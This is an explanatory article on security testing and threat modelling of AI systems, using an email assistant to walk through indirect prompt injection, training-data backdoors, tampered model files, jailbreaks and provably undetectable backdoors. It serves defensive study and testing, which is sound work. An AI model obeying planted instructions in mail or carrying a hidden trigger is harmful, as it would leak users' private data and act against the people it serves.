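# Security testing of AI systems and pipelines: threat modelling and adversarial assessment

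## What security testing of an AI system covers

Security testing of an AI system is the search for ways an attacker could cause harm through a model or the data, software and people around it. An AI system is a model together with the software, data sources, tools and permissions through which people use it. Testers also examine the AI pipeline that produces and runs the model, which includes data collection, training, model files, deployment, retrieval and updates. A mistake early in the pipeline can cause problems much later, in a product whose makers had no part in the mistake.

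AI security began as research on inputs that fool classifiers and on corrupted training data, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). At that time, a model did one bounded job, such as flagging fraud, inside a larger product. General-purpose language models changed that from 2020 onwards. They now write code, work inside company systems and act with growing independence. "AI security" therefore now also covers the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the containment of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using tools. Security practice has lagged behind these changes. In a 2025 World Economic Forum report cited in the paper, 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly within a year, while 37% had a process for checking the security of an AI tool before deploying it.

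### An email assistant, from training data to deployment

AI assistants that read a user's email and can send replies are common. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) notes that Gmail, Outlook and other office suites offer tools that summarise threads and draft replies, often with minimal human oversight. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives examples of what users ask such assistants to do, such as summarise where a project stands, tell regular collaborators about a holiday, or answer a message with whatever information its sender requested. The last task already poses a security problem, because the assistant searches private mail at an outsider's request and sends the outsider what it finds.

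*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) divides an email agent into three parts. A large language model does the reasoning. The software around it, called the framework or middleware, turns the model's output into actions. The email service holds the mailbox and lets the agent search, draft, send or delete messages, depending on the agent's permissions. The model chooses each action based on everything in its input: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the list of available tools, and the text of any messages the software has fetched.

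The model is first trained on text from the public internet. Anyone can publish there, so an attacker can attempt data poisoning, which means altering training or retrieval data so that the system misbehaves. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that scraping a wide range of public sources increases a model's exposure. The supplier then fine-tunes the model, training it further on example answers and human ratings so that it follows instructions and declines harmful ones. An attacker who can influence the data or the training can leave a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. An assistant with a backdoor might sort mail correctly until a message contained the trigger, so a test set without the trigger would not reveal the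 backdoor.

A trained model is distributed as a file, and a file from a careless or hostile source can contain altered weights or malicious code. Vassilev and colleagues observe that with generative AI, separate organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application. The team behind the email assistant may therefore be able to examine little beyond the file it received and the model's behaviour.

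Next the team connects the model to the mailbox, which introduces ordinary software security problems, such as a stolen credential, a bug in the code that opens attachments, or a search index that returns one customer's mail to another. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks of this kind to the older cybersecurity taxonomies, but a tester has to cover them. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from a long-standing software security community, warns that many failures in systems that retrieve documents come from configuration or from the way components are connected, and that testers who only send prompts will miss them. The system fails the test if the index returns a message the user has no right to see, even if the model doesn't use it.

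The remaining classes of attack become possible once the assistant is running. They differ in who the attacker is and what that person can access.

- Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model misreads it, often in ways a person would not notice. A fraudulent message that slips past the mail filter in front of the assistant is an example.
- Extraction means getting protected information out of the system by querying it. The attacker may want passages of the training data, the hidden system prompt, or enough answers to build a working copy of the model.
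- A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to break its own rules. Here the attacker is the person at the keyboard.
- Prompt injection places instructions in text the model reads, and these make it act against its user's or developer's intent. In indirect prompt injection, which some writers call agent hijacking, the instructions arrive in outside content such as an email, web page or file, and the user is usually the victim.

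For the email assistant, indirect prompt injection matters most, because anyone who knows the user's address can put text in front of the model. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a crafted email could expose sensitive data without any action by the user. The paper also explains that the same attack does more damage to an agent than to a chatbot, because a deceived agent can send data out or take irreversible actions rather than just produce misleading text.

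The pipeline continues after deployment. If the supplier issues a new model version or the developer adds a calendar tool, earlier test results no longer describe the current system. The OWASP AI Exchange therefore recommends testing with the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as the live product, and repeating the tests regularly.

### Why a model is an awkward thing to test

A conventional program usually does the same thing when given the same input in the same state, but a language model often does not, because the software that runs it normally picks each word partly at random. A planted message that the email assistant ignores once may work the next time, and a single test run will probably miss a weakness that appears in one run out of fifty. The OWASP AI Exchange therefore recommends rates instead of a single pass or fail, and adds that testers should not dismiss a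 rare outcome with severe consequences just because it is rare. However, *AVISE* (2026) cites an earlier finding that most frameworks for testing language models treat each run as an isolated event.

Testers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts judged successful. It depends on the attacker, the number of tries, and the judge, meaning the rule, model or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, caution that the rate describes a single session and may not be reproducible. They suggest repeating runs to get a ballpark value. Some outcomes are easy to judge, such as whether the assistant sent a particular message. Others, such as a subtly misleading summary, match no simple pattern and need another model or a human reader to judge them.

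A second difficulty is that a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to the flaw behind SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. The comparison worries David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Developers fixed SQL injection with parameterised queries, which stop the database from treating a user's text as a command. They can't build an equivalent barrier into a language model, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

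The two accounts agree on the cause but draw different lessons from the analogy, and the difference affects what testers need to check. If a full fix existed, they could check whether the developer had applied it. Without one, they also have to check what happens after an injection succeeds. David C borrows a rule from an online discussion: a model that processes a party's text should have no more privileges than that party. Under this rule, an assistant would have no access to privileged tools while reading a stranger's email. Testers can check such a limit in the surrounding software, without relying on the model to behave well. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends doing this by sending requests directly to the access controls, because a control written only into the system prompt will not hold against injection.

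The third difference is how flaws are repaired. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) observe in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that common software vulnerabilities tend to come from isolated mistakes, such as a misconfigured access rule, and that a small code change often removes them. A model's failure may not be traceable to an isolated mistake. It arises from weights that nobody wrote by hand, and developers often cannot explain it. For more than a decade, researchers have studied images altered to fool classifiers, but in the view of Sinha and colleagues they have made little progress on robustness.

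The same paper concedes that the contrast is one of degree. Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors, has no general patch either, and the protocol that routes internet traffic is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. Engineers manage both by patching known exploits, making attacks harder and adding layers of defence. Sinha and colleagues propose much the same for AI, and suggest that testers report an unpatchable weakness as a class, with each working attack as a separate instance of it. For example, a developer who blocks one planted email has dealt with one instance, but the underlying weakness remains.

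### Red teaming, penetration tests, scans and benchmarks

People use these four terms loosely, sometimes for the same piece of work. The easiest way to tell them apart is by the question each kind of test answers.

| Kind of test | Question it answers | Applied to the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| AI red teaming | What could an attacker with a given goal achieve, by whatever route works? | Can an outsider obtain private mail? |
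| Penetration test | Which exploitable flaws can testers find in a defined system within an agreed time? | Can testers bypass the permission checks on sending mail? |
| Scan | Does the system show any of the weaknesses a tool knows how to look for? | Which of the tool's test inputs produce a suspect response? |
| Benchmark | How does a model score on a fixed set of tasks, compared with other models? | Which candidate model resists the same set of planted messages most often? |

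AI red teaming means attacking an AI system with its owner's consent, to find weaknesses before real attackers do. Its methods are open-ended, and a good red team uses adaptive attacks, which it revises in response to how the target and its defences behave. Benchmarks use static attacks, which are fixed inputs written without regard to the system under test, because two models' scores are comparable only if both were given the same inputs. A scanner is a tool that sends many test inputs to a model, or inspects its files, and reports suspected weaknesses. It usually comes with a stored set of attacks, and many scanners can vary the wording automatically, which makes them less static than a benchmark but less adaptive than a good red team.

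The OWASP AI Exchange also includes a simpler check, in which a developer runs the model on inputs with known correct outputs and looks for changes. When used for security, this check may reveal that poisoning has permanently altered the model's behaviour.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) says that automated methods blur the line between red teaming and safety benchmarking, so people disagree about what red teaming is and when it works. A company that reports having "red-teamed" its email assistant may have hired specialists for a month or run a script overnight. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also criticizes the field for having no agreed scope or criteria, testing mostly in English, and often examining the model while neglecting the production system around it.

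Sinha and colleagues quantify that last complaint using an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on conventional cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none reported scanning, vulnerability analysis or the exploitation of ordinary software. These counts suggest that AI red teams would test only the email assistant's AI components and cyber red teams only its ordinary software, though published papers are an imperfect guide to practice because much commercial testing is confidential.

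Specialists disagree about whether to merge the two. Some want separate disclosure centres and bug bounties for AI, and fear that cybersecurity practices would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest route, whichever half it runs through. The email assistant example supports their view. A model that can be misled does limited harm if it cannot send anything, and permission to send is fairly harmless in a program that follows only its user. The danger comes from combining the two, which testing each half separately does not examine.

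### Testing AI and testing with AI

In security testing of an AI system, the AI is part of the target. Headlines often group this with a separate activity, using AI to find flaws in software of any kind. XBOW, an automated bug hunter built on AI, is an example of the latter. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that it generated 1,060 findings, which XBOW's makers submitted to HackerOne, a platform where companies receive reports of security flaws.

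XBOW's staff reviewed the tool's reports before submission, which *Cybersecurity AI* treats as proof that even an autonomous tool needs a human safeguard. The review is weak evidence for this, because XBOW's makers say they did it to comply with the platform's policy on automated tools, and they had also built automatic validators to confirm each finding. Success or failure at finding bugs in ordinary software also does not carry over directly to finding weaknesses in a model, where success is often harder to define. When a team uses one model to attack another, the test counts as security testing of AI because its target is a model.

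### The claim about automated tools

Practitioners often say that automated tools alone miss many weaknesses. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) reports from studies of practice that automation widens coverage and finds broad classes of risk, but lacks the grasp of context needed to identify real-world harm. A tool could try thousands of planted messages on the email assistant without detecting that one bland, polite reply had disclosed a confidential merger. Srivastava and colleagues, however, argue that manual testing is slow, expensive and inconsistent, and that people also overlook routes of attack. Both papers favour combining people and machines, so the disagreement is over how much each contributes.

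A tool can miss a flaw in several ways. It may lack the right attack, try it too few times, misclassify the result of a successful attack, or never test the component that contains the flaw. Better software could fix some of these failures, but others would also affect a human tester with the same narrow assignment.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the claim. In experiments with poisoned data and planted backdoors, researchers know what they planted and can count what a method misses. Other experiments compare fixed and adaptive attacks on the same defences, and studies of scanners compare the tools with one another and check their judges. In public competitions, large numbers of people attack shared targets. Reports from working red teams, along with surveys and interviews, describe practice on real products, though the people reporting often have a stake in the answer. Disclosed flaws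 and incidents show what got past any testing that was done, but the disclosures usually don't describe that testing.

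## Threat modelling: analysing the system before attacking it

Before attacking a system, teams usually decide which attacks are worth trying by writing a threat model, an account of what they are protecting, who might attack it, what access those attackers have, what routes they could take and what effect an attack could have. The practice comes from ordinary software development. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) places it in the design phase, when security analysts and people who know the product look for threats, discuss possible attacks and prioritise the threats so they can plan fixes. For an AI system, the threat model also serves as a test plan, so any route missing from it will probably go untested, whether people or tools do the testing.

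### From assets to tests

Threat modelling starts with a list of assets, meaning anything whose theft, alteration or loss would hurt someone. For the email assistant, these include the stored messages, the ability to send mail in the user's name, the credential the software uses to log in to the mailbox, the search index and the model file. The operator's money is also an asset, since an attacker can run up the bill by triggering long computations.

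The team then draws a data flow diagram, with a box for each component and an arrow for each movement of data, and marks the trust boundaries, which are the points where data passes from a less trusted source into a more trusted part of the system. Some are familiar from web software, such as the point where a browser's request reaches the server. Others belong to the AI pipeline, such as the points where public web pages enter the supplier's training set and where the supplier's model file enters the developer's servers. It is easy to overlook the boundary inside the developer's own software, where the framework fetches a message and places it in the model's input. The text may come from a stranger, but the arrow looks safe because both components belong to the developer. The model's output also crosses a boundary, because the framework may act on it.

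*STRIDE-AI* (2026), a threat-modelling method for generative AI, has analysts tag "probabilistic trust boundaries" along the path from incoming data to the model's answer. The word "probabilistic" fits a component that can respond differently to the same message each time it runs.

The next step is to describe the attackers. Vassilev and colleagues sort their goals into availability breakdown (stopping others from using the system), integrity violation (making it perform wrongly) and privacy compromise. For generative AI they add misuse, in which someone gets around the limits a developer has placed on a model. Attackers also differ in how much they know. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the settings, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works and uses the same interface as everyone else. Grey-box attackers fall in between.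 Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, and say researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test a system in the worst case.

An attacker's access is separate from their knowledge. They may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, its source code or the inputs it receives, or they may only be able to send queries. In the taxonomy, backdoor attacks are the only attacks on predictive models (those that classify or forecast rather than generate text) that require control of both the training data and the later input, because the attacker has to plant the trigger and then present it. Needing both usually makes a backdoor harder to exploit, but if an assistant reads mail from strangers, an attacker can present the trigger by sending it an email.

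After describing the attackers, the team traces how they could use their capabilities to cause the harm they want. Many analysts draw an attack tree, with the harm at the top and the ways of causing it as branches below. If the harm is "an outsider reads private mail", one branch is a planted message that makes the assistant forward the mail. Others are a stolen credential, a malicious model file and a bug in the search index. Some branches require several conditions to hold. The planted message works only if the model follows it and the software then allows the mail to be sent, so a defender can close that branch by preventing either. But the defender has to close every branch, because any one of them is enough to cause the harm.

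The next step is to rank the threats. Srivastava and colleagues distinguish a threat, a potential source of harm, from a risk, which also includes the likelihood and severity of that harm. *STRIDE-AI* gives each risk a numerical score and labels anything above 20 critical. Such scores help a team compare its own threats, but the inputs are estimates, so a 21 may not differ meaningfully from a 19. Catalogues of attacks give limited help with ranking. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for scoring AI risks, notes that MITRE ATLAS, one of the main catalogues, is not a scoring framework. Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application.

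Finally, the team turns each threat it has decided to pursue into a test that states where the attacker starts and what counts as success. "Prompt injection" alone is too vague. A usable test is whether a sender with no account, whose only access is a single message, can cause the assistant to disclose the contents of a different message. A judge can decide this by inspecting the outgoing mail. *STRIDE-AI* prescribes tools for this step, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox for altered inputs and the scanner Garak for known jailbreaks. A missing permission check falls outside both uses and needs a conventional software test, and a weakness in how the supplier collects training data may require a review of records instead of an attack.

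### Working backwards from the harm

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe a scheme with which Microsoft's AI red team records every attack in the same form. It has five parts:

- The system is the model or application under test.
- The actor is the person whom the testers imitate.
- Tactics, techniques and procedures are the stages of the attack, the methods at each stage and the exact steps.
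- The weakness is the vulnerability that makes the attack possible.
- The impact is the harm that follows.

The paper illustrates the scheme with an assistant that summarises email. The actor is a scammer, the technique is indirect prompt injection, and the weakness is that the model has difficulty telling system instructions from user data. The planted message makes the assistant show the user a malicious link. The impact depends on the link, which might steal data or install malware. Separating weakness from impact is useful because the same weakness can be trivial in one product and serious in another.

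The actor can be an attacker or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. Microsoft's testers imitate both, so the scheme covers safety problems as well as attacks. It also allows for an attack that combines several techniques and exploits several weaknesses, which is easy to miss in a table with one row per vulnerability.

Although impact comes last in the scheme, Bullwinkel and colleagues advise teams to start there and work backwards to possible attack paths. They argue that starting with attack strategies is less likely to produce findings tied to real-world risks. To anticipate impacts, they consider what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model may be unable to read encoded instructions, so testing it with them would probably waste effort, while a larger model may decode and obey them. The same model also poses far more risk when summarising patient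 records than when helping with creative writing.

The advice is based on Microsoft's experience with more than 100 products, not on a comparison with teams that started from attack techniques. It suits the email assistant, because starting from "private mail reaches an outsider" leads a team to examine the search index and the login system as readily as the model. But a team can only work backwards from harms it has thought of. Going through a catalogue of known attacks may reveal others, so it makes sense to work in both directions.

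### NIST's taxonomy and MITRE ATLAS

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which NIST publishes as AI 100-2, is the most systematic of the main catalogues. Its current edition dates from March 2025. It classifies an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge, and it gives each class an identifier. A class can appear under several goals. For generative AI, the taxonomy lists indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy. For the email assistant, that suggests testing separately whether a planted message can stop the assistant working, falsify a summary or leak a document.

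The taxonomy suits the part of a threat model that describes the attacker, and it gives testers precise terms for their assumptions. Vassilev and colleagues do not claim to be exhaustive. They counted more than 11,354 references on adversarial machine learning on one preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, helps a team lay out the sequence of an attack, whereas NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks by type. ATLAS borrows its structure from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. Tactics are the attacker's goals at each stage, such as gaining initial access or taking data out, and techniques are the methods for achieving them. Case studies show how techniques combine in particular attacks.

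ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique, using three levels defined in MITRE's *Updates* (2025). A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has appeared in a real incident. The levels help with ranking techniques, though one that no criminal has used may still be the easiest way into a particular product.

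The ATLAS catalogue grows as new cases are analysed. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE analysed incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. The team mapped the incidents to ATLAS, drew the flow of each attack and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers depend on. A chokepoint is a promising place for a control and a test, because blocking it may close several attack routes at once. In the email assistant, the permission to send mail is the chokepoint for every attack that uses the assistant to get data out.

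*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), which presents a rival framework, criticises ATLAS for relying on documented attacks rather than possible future ones, for gaps in its coverage of agents and of attacks that mix text with images or sound, and for not prescribing controls. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) lists five kinds of attack that it could not find in ATLAS, including property inference (working out general facts about the training data) and Rowhammer attacks (which corrupt a computer's memory). NIST's taxonomy does list property inference, so using it alongside ATLAS fills at least that gap.

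Some of Cisco's criticism of ATLAS is out of date. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with 16 companies added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies, and extended the coverage of agents. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly. Cisco's point about controls is partly a matter of wording, because ATLAS lists mitigations but does not require anyone to adopt them.

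### The OWASP lists

The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), part of the same wider community as the OWASP AI Exchange, maintains two top-ten lists, one for language models and one for agents. The email assistant needs to be checked against both. The lists are shorter than the other catalogues, and developers without security training can use them. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's analysis, the language-model list covers the model as a component of an application, while the agentic list covers it as an actor with tools, memory and effects on other systems.

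| No. | Language-model applications (August 2026) | Agentic applications (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Tool misuse |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Identity and privilege abuse |
| 4 | Supply chain | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Unexpected code execution |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Memory and context poisoning |
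| 7 | Misinformation | Insecure inter-agent communication |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Cascading failures |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Human-agent trust exploitation |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Rogue agents |

Excessive agency means giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. Hidden context includes the system prompt, tool descriptions and other material given to the model but not shown to the user. OWASP tells developers to assume that outsiders can discover it, so a threat model should not treat a secret system prompt as a defence. Vector and embedding weaknesses are flaws in the search technology that finds relevant documents for a model. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, written in partnership with the project, an attacker may be able to infer what is in other customers' documents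 even when the login controls work.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) links most of its entries to incidents and cites EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw, as an example of goal hijack. Several entries describe threats that testing single exchanges would miss. In memory poisoning, for instance, planted content changes an agent's behaviour long after the conversation in which it arrived.

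The 2026 language-model list is the first to use incident data in its ranking. ReversingLabs, another vendor, reports that the project gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and that 6,639 of these incidents had enough detail to classify. The practitioners' vote still counts for three-quarters of the ranking, and the incident data counts for one-quarter.

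Prompt injection, the top entry, came first in the vote but would not have made the list on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes the low counts to teams working hard to prevent injection, so that fewer successful attacks reach the databases. That is plausible, but the counts would also be low if victims failed to notice injections, or if the databases recorded the resulting leak instead of its cause. Invicti therefore goes too far in concluding from the low counts that the defences are working.

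Misinformation showed the opposite gap, ranking near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record. A model can mislead people without an attacker, so the ranking covers failures in general, not only attacks. A team that copies the list's order into its own threat model would be adopting priorities averaged across very different systems.

### STRIDE, adapted to machine learning

STRIDE, Microsoft's method for finding threats in any software, is older and more general than the other catalogues. It is named after six categories of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Analysts consider each category at each component or exchange in the data flow diagram. STRIDE is therefore more of a procedure than a collection of attacks, and it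 can lead a team to a threat that nobody has published.

The categories need some reinterpretation for AI. *STRIDE-AI* extends tampering from changing code to contaminating the statistical make-up of training data, and treats jailbreaking as elevation of privilege. Jailbreaking fits that category a little loosely, because a user who jailbreaks a chatbot gets text that the developer wanted to withhold but may gain no new permissions. Indirect prompt injection of the email assistant fits better, because a stranger with no rights over the mailbox ends up using the owner's. Repudiation also applies to AI. If the assistant sends a damaging message and the logs do not record the model's input, nobody can establish whether the user or an outsider caused it.

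Mauri and Damiani's earlier extension of STRIDE for machine-learning pipelines is also called STRIDE-AI. According to *CORTEX*, that version helps analysts identify threats but does not score their severity, whereas the 2026 method does. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks specific to AI agents, such as unsafe tool use.

### The email assistant as a threat model

Suppose the assistant runs on a shared web service, uses a model from an outside supplier, and can search, read and send mail without asking for approval. The team begins with the worst outcomes, which are private mail reaching an outsider and the assistant acting against its user. The table shows four routes to these outcomes.

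| Route | What the attacker needs | Possible harm | Where the catalogues place it | Resulting test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data: poisoned text leaves a backdoor | Influence over text the supplier collects, then a message with the trigger | Assistant misbehaves when it reads the trigger | NIST: backdoor poisoning. ATLAS: poison training data. OWASP: data and model poisoning. STRIDE: tampering | Review the supplier's data controls; look for unexplained behaviour in the model |
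| Model file or software dependency: a tampered file | A way to alter a file before the developer installs it | Hostile code reaches mailboxes and credentials | NIST: supply chain attacks. ATLAS: AI supply chain compromise. OWASP: supply chain. STRIDE: tampering | Check the origin and integrity of each file; scan it; load it in isolation |
| Incoming mail: indirect prompt injection | The user's address | Assistant sends private mail to an outsider | NIST: indirect prompt injection. ATLAS: LLM prompt injection. OWASP: prompt injection, agent goal hijack. STRIDE: elevation of privilege | Send varied planted messages repeatedly; inspect tool use and outgoing mail |
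| Ordinary web flaw: a missing permission check | An account on the service | One customer reads another's mail | Outside NIST's taxonomy. STRIDE: information disclosure | Check with test accounts that each can reach only its own data |

Incoming mail should probably rank first, because it requires the least effort from the attacker. The web flaw comes second, since one bug could expose every customer, but it might still be worth testing first because the test is quick and gives a clear result. The tampered file comes third. It would do more damage than a single planted message, but the attacker has to get past the supplier or the developer's installation process. Training data comes last for this team, mostly because it is hard for an attacker to target one particular product through public text and the developer can do little about it. The model's supplier would have good reason to rank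 it much higher, because its training data affects many products.

The order would change if the assistant could only draft replies and the user had to approve each one. A planted message would then have to get past both the assistant and the user, so the risk would be lower, but not zero. OWASP's agentic list includes human-agent trust exploitation, in which a polished explanation persuades a person to approve a harmful action, so the approval step would need testing with real users.

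An attacker may combine routes that the table treats separately. A planted message that fails to get mail out through the send function might succeed through a flaw in the web page that displays the assistant's reply. The data flow diagram helps here because it shows which components the two routes share.

### Evidence on how well the methods work

A team can use a finished threat model to check that each trust boundary on the diagram has either a test or a written reason for leaving it out, and to decide what to test first and why. The model cannot show whether an attack will succeed. Its entry for messages that an attacker plants in incoming mail would be the same whether the attack worked nine times in ten or never.

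Completeness is harder to judge, because nobody has a full list of threats to compare with. Catalogues can also go out of date quickly. The September 2025 version of MITRE's ATLAS had 66 techniques, and the May 2026 version had 101 (MITRE, 2026). Some of the additions may be finer divisions of known attacks, but a team that relied on ATLAS alone in September would still have worked from a list about two-thirds as long as the one published in May.

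*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) scores 16 security frameworks on their coverage of 193 threats to systems of AI agents, in nine categories. A framework receives one point for minimal guidance on a threat, two for moderate or indirect coverage, and three for a direct and specific mitigation. A threat counts as covered at two points or more. OWASP's agentic work came first with 65.3%, followed by MITRE ATLAS with 52.8%. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a governance document separate from the attack taxonomy, scored 48.7%.

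The threshold is generous. OWASP's agentic material gave direct and specific mitigations for only about 28 of the 193 threats (14.5%), and ATLAS did so for 9.8%. The study also scores the documents rather than their use in practice, where skilled analysts might find threats that their framework omits and careless ones might miss threats that it describes in detail.

Such percentages depend heavily on which threats are counted. *MCP-38* (2026) examines a narrower subject, the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. It rates the coverage of NIST's risk framework as "none", although the same framework covered nearly half of the 193 agent threats in the other study. *MCP-38* also describes a tool that changes its behaviour after the user has come to rely on it. This threat partly matches several entries in OWASP's agentic list but none exactly, so the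 list gives engineers little guidance on handling it.

Two applied studies argue for MAESTRO, a method that examines an agent system layer by layer. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) chose it for agents that use the web, arguing that methods based on STRIDE have focused on attacks on the model itself, such as poisoning. That may be true of some of these methods, but the original STRIDE covers stolen credentials and unauthorised actions in any software. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), which applies MAESTRO to a network-monitoring agent, argues that STRIDE, PASTA (another general method) and OWASP's language-model list cannot trace a threat through an agent's memory, planning and use of tools. OWASP's agentic list, published four months later, includes memory poisoning and cascading failures. Both studies chose MAESTRO in advance and argued for it from the nature of agents, so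 they show that it is usable but not that it finds more threats than other methods. *ASTRIDE* compares several methods, but by their features rather than the threats they find.

A stronger test would have similar teams analyse the same AI system using different methods, then count the real threats each team found and missed. Researchers have run experiments of this kind on ordinary software. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) reviews one in which teams that applied STRIDE to each interaction between components did better than teams that applied it to each component alone. That result is encouraging for AI systems, where many problems arise between components, but it may not carry over. Participants can also differ from working analysts. In the 2022 replication of the STRIDE comparison, most said they were new to secure design techniques.

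Findings about threat modelling methods do not always replicate. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which a visual risk assessment method was more effective than a textual one for identifying threats, and a later replication in which the two were statistically equivalent. It also cites a case study of five software projects that identified 21 challenges in adopting threat modelling. A team may therefore gain more from learning one method properly than from searching for the best one.

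Several groups are trying to automate threat modelling. *Graph of Effort* (2025) mentions a web application that helps analysts identify threats by querying security databases, including ATLAS, and *ASTRIDE* uses AI models to analyse system diagrams. Automation could make threat modelling easy enough to repeat after every change to a product. However, the analysis is only as complete as its inputs, so it will miss any connection left out of the diagram.

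Someone has to decide which threats on a list are real, so a longer list is not necessarily better. The 2024 registered report, a study whose design is published before the data are collected, describes a planned experiment on whether diagrams and language models help people make that decision for two software scenarios. None of the earlier experiments it reviews had examined how to help people make it.

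## Theory: what a test can and cannot prove

Suppose testers send the email assistant 300 planted messages and it never leaks private mail in response. The result rules out some attack success rates but not others.

### Counting clean tries

If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all n tries fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. The bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 tries with no successes, a success rate of about 1% therefore remains possible.

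The same rule is familiar in medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. They wanted surgeons to remember it when they read of a zero complication rate or had not yet had a disaster of their own.

An attacker can also try more than once. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At 1% per try, an attacker who sends 100 emails, which costs almost nothing, has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

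| Clean tries | Success rate still possible | Attacker's chance with 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 99.8% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

These figures hold only if the tries are independent and the judge is perfect. Three hundred light rewordings of one planted message are closer to a single test than to 300, because whatever makes one fail probably makes the others fail too. If the judge catches only half of the successful attacks, the upper bound on the success rate doubles, to 2% for 300 tries with no detected success.

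### When the attacker chooses the input

The 3/n bound applies to the average success rate over the inputs that the tester sampled. An attacker looks for the best input they can find, which may succeed far more often than the average. A success rate of 0.5% could mean that every planted message has a 0.5% chance of working, or that one message in 200 works every time and the rest never do. Three hundred tries without a success cannot rule out either possibility, and in the second case an attacker who finds the right message needs only one try. If the tester sampled only English text and the weakness is in how the model processes another language, testing more English messages will not reveal it.

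Small changes of wording can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was below one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A tester who sent only the original wording 300 times would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers. The resulting upper bound of 1% would have been correct for that wording, but could be far too low for someone who phrased the request differently.

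Testers can use adaptive attacks to search for the worst input. This makes them more likely to find a failure, but if they find none, they cannot apply the 3/n bound, because they did not draw their attempts at random from a fixed set. The value of a search that finds no failure then depends on the testers' skill, which is much harder to quantify.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Being able to choose any input does not help a tester find every weakness. For example, a bank might pay an outside firm to train a model for approving loans, then check the model's accuracy on its own records. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer could keep a secret key that shows how to flip the decision on any application by changing it very slightly. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient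 test would reveal this backdoor to the bank. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

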